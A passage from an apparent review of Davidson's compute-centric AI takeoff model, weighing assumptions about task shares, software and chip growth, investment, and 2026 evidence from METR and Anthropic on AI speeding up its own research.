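The same code also links the compute requirements of the easiest tasks to those of the hardest. Raising the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP, while keeping the 20 percent threshold at 10³², lowers the compute needed for 5 percent of tasks from about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP to 3 × 10²⁹. Investors then wake up more than two years earlier, even though the change was meant to affect only the hardest tasks. There is no obvious reason to expect such a link in reality, so users should be wary of results that depend on what happens before 20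 percent.

### Can one number describe what AI can do?

In Davidson's framework, more effective compute lets AI do more tasks in a fixed order. This leaves out different ways of being capable, such as being excellent at mathematics but poor at running a long project. *GATE* makes the same simplification, which Epoch's researchers list as a limitation.

Models that treat ability as a single scale tend to make takeoff look fast. Davidson mentions one that gives an interval of only 0.5 to 2 years. He objects that AI will probably surpass people at some tasks long before others, and he tries to account for this with a wider gap.

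The reviewer thinks the gap is still too narrow. The gap should run from the economically useful tasks that are easiest for AI to those that are hardest, so progress within a single skill is poor evidence of its size. For example, only the best Go players can earn a living from the game, so the range from beginner to champion is much wider than the range that matters economically. But studying only Go also misses the differences between Go and other work.

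The reviewer also objects to averaging the estimates from brains and from language tests, because both are minimum sizes for the gap, so the gap must be at least as large as the higher one. On this view, the language tests alone imply a gap of at least about 4 or 5 OOMs. It could exceed 8 if some work also needs much more training compute.

This is a good objection to the averaging, and it points to a longer takeoff. But it doesn't answer Davidson's argument that employers may find it hard to automate only part of a job, which is a reason to expect a narrower gap.

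The history of game-playing AI is another reason to expect a slower takeoff. According to AI Impacts, a research group, AI took decades to cross the range of human skill in chess, Go and draughts. Davidson suggests several explanations, including slower growth in investment and the fact that AI wasn't speeding up its own development. Professional players also cover a much narrower range of skill than all human players. He considers the question unresolved and very important.

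Davidson's measure of software progress could make his forecast too slow. He treats better software as multiplying the value of every FLOP by the same amount, but some improvements help more in larger training runs. Using results from Droppo and Elibol (2021), the reviewer finds that a tenfold increase in compute for a transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, is equivalent to about a 15-fold increase for an LSTM, an older kind. Over the 12 orders of magnitude from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP, this difference compounds to an extra factor of about 150.

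We can't predict from one past change in network design how future improvements will work. But if several of them worked the same way, training runs would reach the requirement for full automation much sooner than in Davidson's model.

### Investment, workers, data and delays

Davidson's assumptions about how investors respond to better AI could be wrong in either direction. He thinks his hardware forecast may be a little slow, because annual research budgets could more than double at once. But new researchers may take years to become useful, and chip production is hard to expand.

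Assuming that displaced workers move to new tasks immediately makes modeled progress too fast, because in reality fewer people would be available to help improve AI. Davidson replies that this matters less if AI takes over only parts of jobs.

Leaving out data could make the model's takeoff too fast or too slow. Developers might need years to collect examples of specialist work, or AI might help them produce those examples quickly. Davidson suggests that a fuller model could let developers cross the gap with either more compute or better data. Some of the same forces, such as rising investment, would affect both, but unlike compute, the supply of high-quality data isn't already doubling every one to three years.

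Delays in deployment mostly lengthen the interval. Davidson's definition of "readily" partly accounts for these delays by narrowing the gap, but the reviewer doubts that a narrower gap can replace a delay, because the two have different effects near the end of takeoff.

If each new AI system takes at least three months to start helping with research on the next one, there can be at most four rounds of improvement a year, however capable the systems become. Narrowing the gap shortens takeoff but doesn't cap the number of rounds per year. For progress to keep accelerating without limit, the delay would have to shrink towards zero. Davidson thinks better AI may reduce delays, but the reviewer wants the model to include them explicitly.

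### Sudden jumps

The framework also assumes that AI improves smoothly as developers add compute and do more research. If a new idea suddenly made AI much more capable, takeoff could be very fast even with a wide gap.

The reviewer considers this a serious possibility and cites chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This can greatly improve the answers without further training, so estimates of the training compute saved by better algorithms don't include this gain. The reviewer "wouldn't be shocked" if another such trick led to full automation within a few years.

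Davidson finds the specific arguments for jumps unconvincing, but his 6 percent estimate allows for them. Takeoff could also be slower if existing methods stopped improving at, say, 60 percent of tasks and researchers took a decade to find better ones. His framework doesn't represent this case, because it assumes that the methods of 2020 could have automated every task with enough compute.

The reviewer compares the exercise to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft, but still considers it a useful baseline. One proposed test is to start the model in 2012 and check how well it predicts the next ten years of AI progress. This would be weak evidence, since Davidson chose many of the model's settings using data from those years. The reviewer therefore also asks for surprising predictions about the near future, so that people can find out early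 whether to trust the model.

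## Do the assumed speeds match observed AI progress?

AI software and the world's supply of AI chips have both grown much faster than Davidson assumed in 2023. At the measured rates, effective compute would cross his gap of 4 orders of magnitude in about 3.4 years without any help from AI, compared with 8 years in his simple version. But the software estimates are very uncertain, and some of the growth may be hard to sustain.

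### How fast software improves

Davidson assumed that software efficiency would double every 2.5 years before wake-up, or grow about 1.3-fold a year. Most later estimates for language models are much higher. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates of 3-fold a year for pre-training (the first stage of training) and 3.5-fold for the whole process. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three other figures, which all imply that the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months.

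Some estimates are higher still. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that software improves about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, based on the least computation any model has used to reach each level of ability.

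Researchers usually get these estimates by choosing a level of ability and checking how much less computation later models need to reach it. They have few models to compare, and developers have published little about the computation they have used since 2024. One such comparison produced an implausible gain of 30,000 times a year. Developers also tune models for popular tests, so the estimates may overstate progress on real work. Davidson chose a low figure partly for that reason.

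Much of the measured gain may also come from better data. One method is distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities but took only 3 percent of the computation to train. Distillation helps developers catch up with less computation, but only after somebody has trained the larger model. The figure of 60 times a year is therefore a poor measure of how fast the most advanced AI improves.

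Some of the gain also depends on larger training runs. When Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with an older LSTM, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending this trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a total gain of over 20,000 times, mostly from just two changes in method. Progress can then look like a steady stream of inventions when developers are really applying a few old ones at a larger scale. (The largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers five OOMs.)

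If this explanation is right, software progress will slow when training runs stop growing. But Ho points out that AI improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that improvement more easily.

The highest estimates of software progress are also hard to reconcile with Davidson's thresholds. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If software had improved tenfold every year since 2020, a run of the same size in 2026 would be equivalent to about 5 × 10³¹ FLOP in 2020. That is close to the 10³² FLOP at which Davidson expected AI to perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks, but AI can probably automate only a few percent. If software had improved threefold a year, the run would be equivalent to about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than three orders of magnitude below the threshold. Either software has improved much less than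 tenfold a year on the tasks that matter, or the threshold is higher than Davidson thought.

### How fast computing power grows

Training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Davidson's speeds of 0.7 and later 0.4 OOMs a year also include software. He expected training compute alone to grow about 3.4-fold a year just after wake-up and less than twofold a year after that.

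At 5 times a year, training compute adds 0.7 OOMs a year. Software that improves 3 times a year adds another 0.48, for a total of about 1.2. The table shows how long a gap of 4 OOMs would take to cross at this and other speeds, before any additional help from AI:

| Software gain per year | Training compute stays the same | Grows 3.3 times a year | Grows 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (Davidson, before wake-up) | 33 years | 6.3 years | 4.9 years |
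| 3 times | 8.4 years | 4.0 years | 3.4 years |
| 10 times | 4.0 years | 2.6 years | 2.4 years |

The 3.4-year interval is close to Davidson's median of about three years, but his median depends on a large speed-up from AI research. A similar speed-up on top of the measured rates would make the interval much shorter.

If training runs grow fivefold each year for 3.4 years, they will end up about 240 times as large. If computation gets cheaper at the rate Davidson assumed for the period just after wake-up, spending per run would have to rise about a hundredfold, for example from 1 billion dollars now to 100 billion.

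The pace in the middle column is easier to sustain, because the world's supply of AI computing power is growing about 3.3-fold a year. Davidson expected it to grow only about 1.6-fold a year after wake-up. Recent data from one large supplier don't suggest a slowdown, since the computing power of the AI chips that Broadcom ships doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

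More chips don't automatically mean larger training runs, though. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. Electricity, finance and local opposition could also limit the supply of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because residents opposed them.

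### Investors didn't wait for 6 percent

Davidson's best guess was that investors would "wake up" when AI could readily automate 6 percent of cognitive tasks. He expected world spending on AI chips to grow by about 22 percent a year after that. When he wrote, companies were investing tens of billions of dollars a year in AI. In 2026, four American companies planned to invest 725 billion dollars, up 77 percent on the year before, according to Tom's Hardware.

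Yet the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was only about 0.1 percent of world output. AI could probably automate no more than a few percent of tasks, which is still below Davidson's threshold.

Investors seem to have responded to growth and expectations instead. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in three months. AI companies still fund most of their spending with investors' money rather than sales.

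An early wake-up means AI reaches 20 percent sooner, but it could also lengthen the climb from 20 to 100 percent by using up room for larger training runs too soon. In Davidson's simple version, increasing one run's share of the world's chips covers 1 of the 4 OOMs. If developers had used up all that room before AI reached 20 percent, crossing the gap at 0.4 OOMs a year would take 10 years instead of 8.

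The faster growth in chips more than makes up for this. If training runs grew only as fast as the world's supply of chips, and software improved threefold each year, crossing the gap would take about 4 years. So Davidson's mistake about the size of the investment response matters more than his mistake about its date.

But investment can't keep growing at this pace for long. If the four companies' spending grew by 77 percent every year, it would rise from about 0.6 percent of world output in 2026 to more than 5 percent in 2030.

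### How much AI research does AI do?

AI companies don't publish the share of research tasks that AI can automate. As Tadepalli notes, there is no agreed way to measure it, and each company reports different statistics. Most of the available figures come from Anthropic:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
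| Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025, over 80% in May 2026 |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as much in mid-2026 as in 2024 |
| How often Claude made better research decisions than people | 50% for models from 2025, 64% in April 2026 |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used for AI coding | 100 times as large after six months, as of July 2026 |

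The 26 percent figure comes from Anthropic's September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, and the share of merged code comes from its June essay *When AI builds itself*. Cunningham and colleagues report the other three measures.

None of these is the automated share (f) in a growth model. Humans supervise the 26 percent of the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude leads. The figure also describes the work Anthropic does now, not a fixed list of tasks, so Claude's share rises if it takes on a lot of extra work that nobody would have paid a person to do, even if people keep all their old tasks.

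The same problem affects the figure for code. If engineers keep writing 100 lines a day and Claude adds another 400, Claude writes 80 percent of the code but has taken over none of the engineers' work. Writing code is also only part of research. OpenAI's hundredfold increase is even harder to interpret, because OpenAI didn't publish the starting level.

Another approach is to measure whether AI progress has sped up. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and studied its internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured this with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results into one number.

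METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that about 80 percent of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI).

A rough calculation shows what this could mean for f. If the old speed of progress is 1, compute provides 0.6 and software 0.4, as in the case where compute grows fivefold a year and software improves threefold. The speed is now 1.9 and compute still provides 0.6, so software provides 1.3. If 0.7 of that 1.3 comes from AI's extra help, software would provide 0.6 without it, so software research is moving about 2.2 times as fast as it otherwise would.

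In a task-based model with σ at 2/3, a 2.2-fold boost implies that AI has taken over between 23 percent of research tasks (if AI is unlimited) and 55 percent (if it only keeps pace with people). But Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly use AI as an assistant. The models assign each task to either people or machines, so they are poorly suited to representing a researcher who does everything a little faster with AI's help.

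The evidence for the acceleration has other weaknesses. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. METR therefore gives a wider range for the acceleration, 1.3 to 3 times.

The result also depends partly on models that outsiders can't test. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including Anthropic's newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most useful. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details could help other companies go faster. That concern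 is reasonable, but without the evidence the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

Reports from staff are much weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, because people answered quickly and an individual's productivity isn't the same as the company's. In its May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had similarly criticized an earlier staff survey for problems including its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

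If all leading developers sped up as much as Anthropic, and the index rose by the same amount with each order of magnitude of effective compute, the 3.4 years would shrink to about 1.8. Both assumptions are doubtful. The index also covers easily checked tasks, so it is weak evidence of how fast AI is learning the hardest work in the economy.

### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

AI can speed up its own development without the acceleration being self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep getting faster even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They estimate whether each improvement in AI adds enough research to produce another improvement of the same size.

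Their calculation has three steps. First, better AI increases the amount of research. Second, more research improves software efficiency. They assume that a 1 percent increase in research eventually improves efficiency by 1 percent, because both have been growing about threefold a year. Third, better software makes AI more capable. In past data, each 1 percent increase in effective compute came with a gain of about 0.065 ECI points.

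The loop therefore sustains itself only if a one-point ECI gain increases research by about 15 percent, because 15 percent better software adds roughly one more point. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point.

The best available estimate is that programmers' productivity rises by about 9 percent for each point a model gains in score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped programmers. Anthropic's staff later reported that a model from the same period as Opus 4.8 made them four times as productive. An increase of 9 percent per point, compounded over 16 points, gives that factor of four. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration isn't yet self-sustaining but may become so.

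This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. If software improves tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still grows threefold, each increase in research effort achieves about twice as much. The threshold then falls to about 7 percent, so 9 percent is enough.

But 9 percent is probably too high. The fourfold gain is self-reported and covers only human work, while research also needs computing power for experiments. If human work makes up a third of research input, a fourfold gain in its productivity raises total research by about 60 percent, or about 3 percent per point, which is below both thresholds.

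Whether the effect is growing matters more. Anthropic's staff reported twice the productivity gain from the newest internal model that they had reported from Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If that were accurate and applied to all research, it would meet the 15 percent threshold as long as the new model scored no more than about 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5. METR's criticism of such surveys applies here too, so the result is mainly a guide to what to measure next.

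METR's finding that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues, because Anthropic's computing power was still growing. METR also found no sign of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways an acceleration could be limited. First, AI may improve only some parts of the training process. If two steps each account for half the cost of training and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by only about half. Second, AI may get much better at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, without improving as much elsewhere. AI research could then speed up dramatically while the last tasks in the wider economy took as long to automate as before. Davidson's framework can't easily represent this uneven progress because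 it uses a single scale of ability.

### Milestones instead of task shares

Nobody can directly observe when AI passes 20 percent of cognitive tasks, so newer forecasts often use other milestones. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, built its model around an "automated coder", meaning AI that can do all the programming at a company developing advanced AI. The model predicts when this will happen largely from METR's time horizons, then simulates how AI would take over other parts of research, such as choosing which experiments to run. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses a more demanding milestone, AI that can build its own successor. In May 2026, he gave a 60 percent chance that this would happen by the end of 2028.

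These milestones are easier to check than a percentage of all work, and forecasters can compare their predictions with new data every few months. They also focus on AI research, where AI begins to help with its own development. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that they have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The author expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by having it practise tasks) takes up a large share of spending on computing and has less room to expand.

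A forecast based on time horizons still needs a threshold, and the choice can matter as much as Davidson's 20 percent. The table shows how long AI would take to reach two possible requirements for an automated coder, starting from a horizon of 16 hours:

| Required time horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work (160 hours) | 13 months | 23 months |
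| One year of work (2,000 hours) | 28 months | 49 months |

Nobody knows which requirement is right, and both are far longer than any of METR's timed test tasks. Time horizons are also usually measured at a 50 percent success rate, which is too low for a company to hand over all its programming to AI.

Forecasters who stop using task shares also lose the link between their forecasts and economic output. If programming makes up 40 percent of AI research, an automated coder would multiply research output by 1.7 to 4.6 with σ at 2/3. If it makes up 20 percent, output would at most roughly double. We can't infer programming's share from the milestone alone, and we can infer even less about when AI could do the work of lawyers or plumbers. Converting time horizons into task shares, as Tadepalli does, is one way to restore the link.
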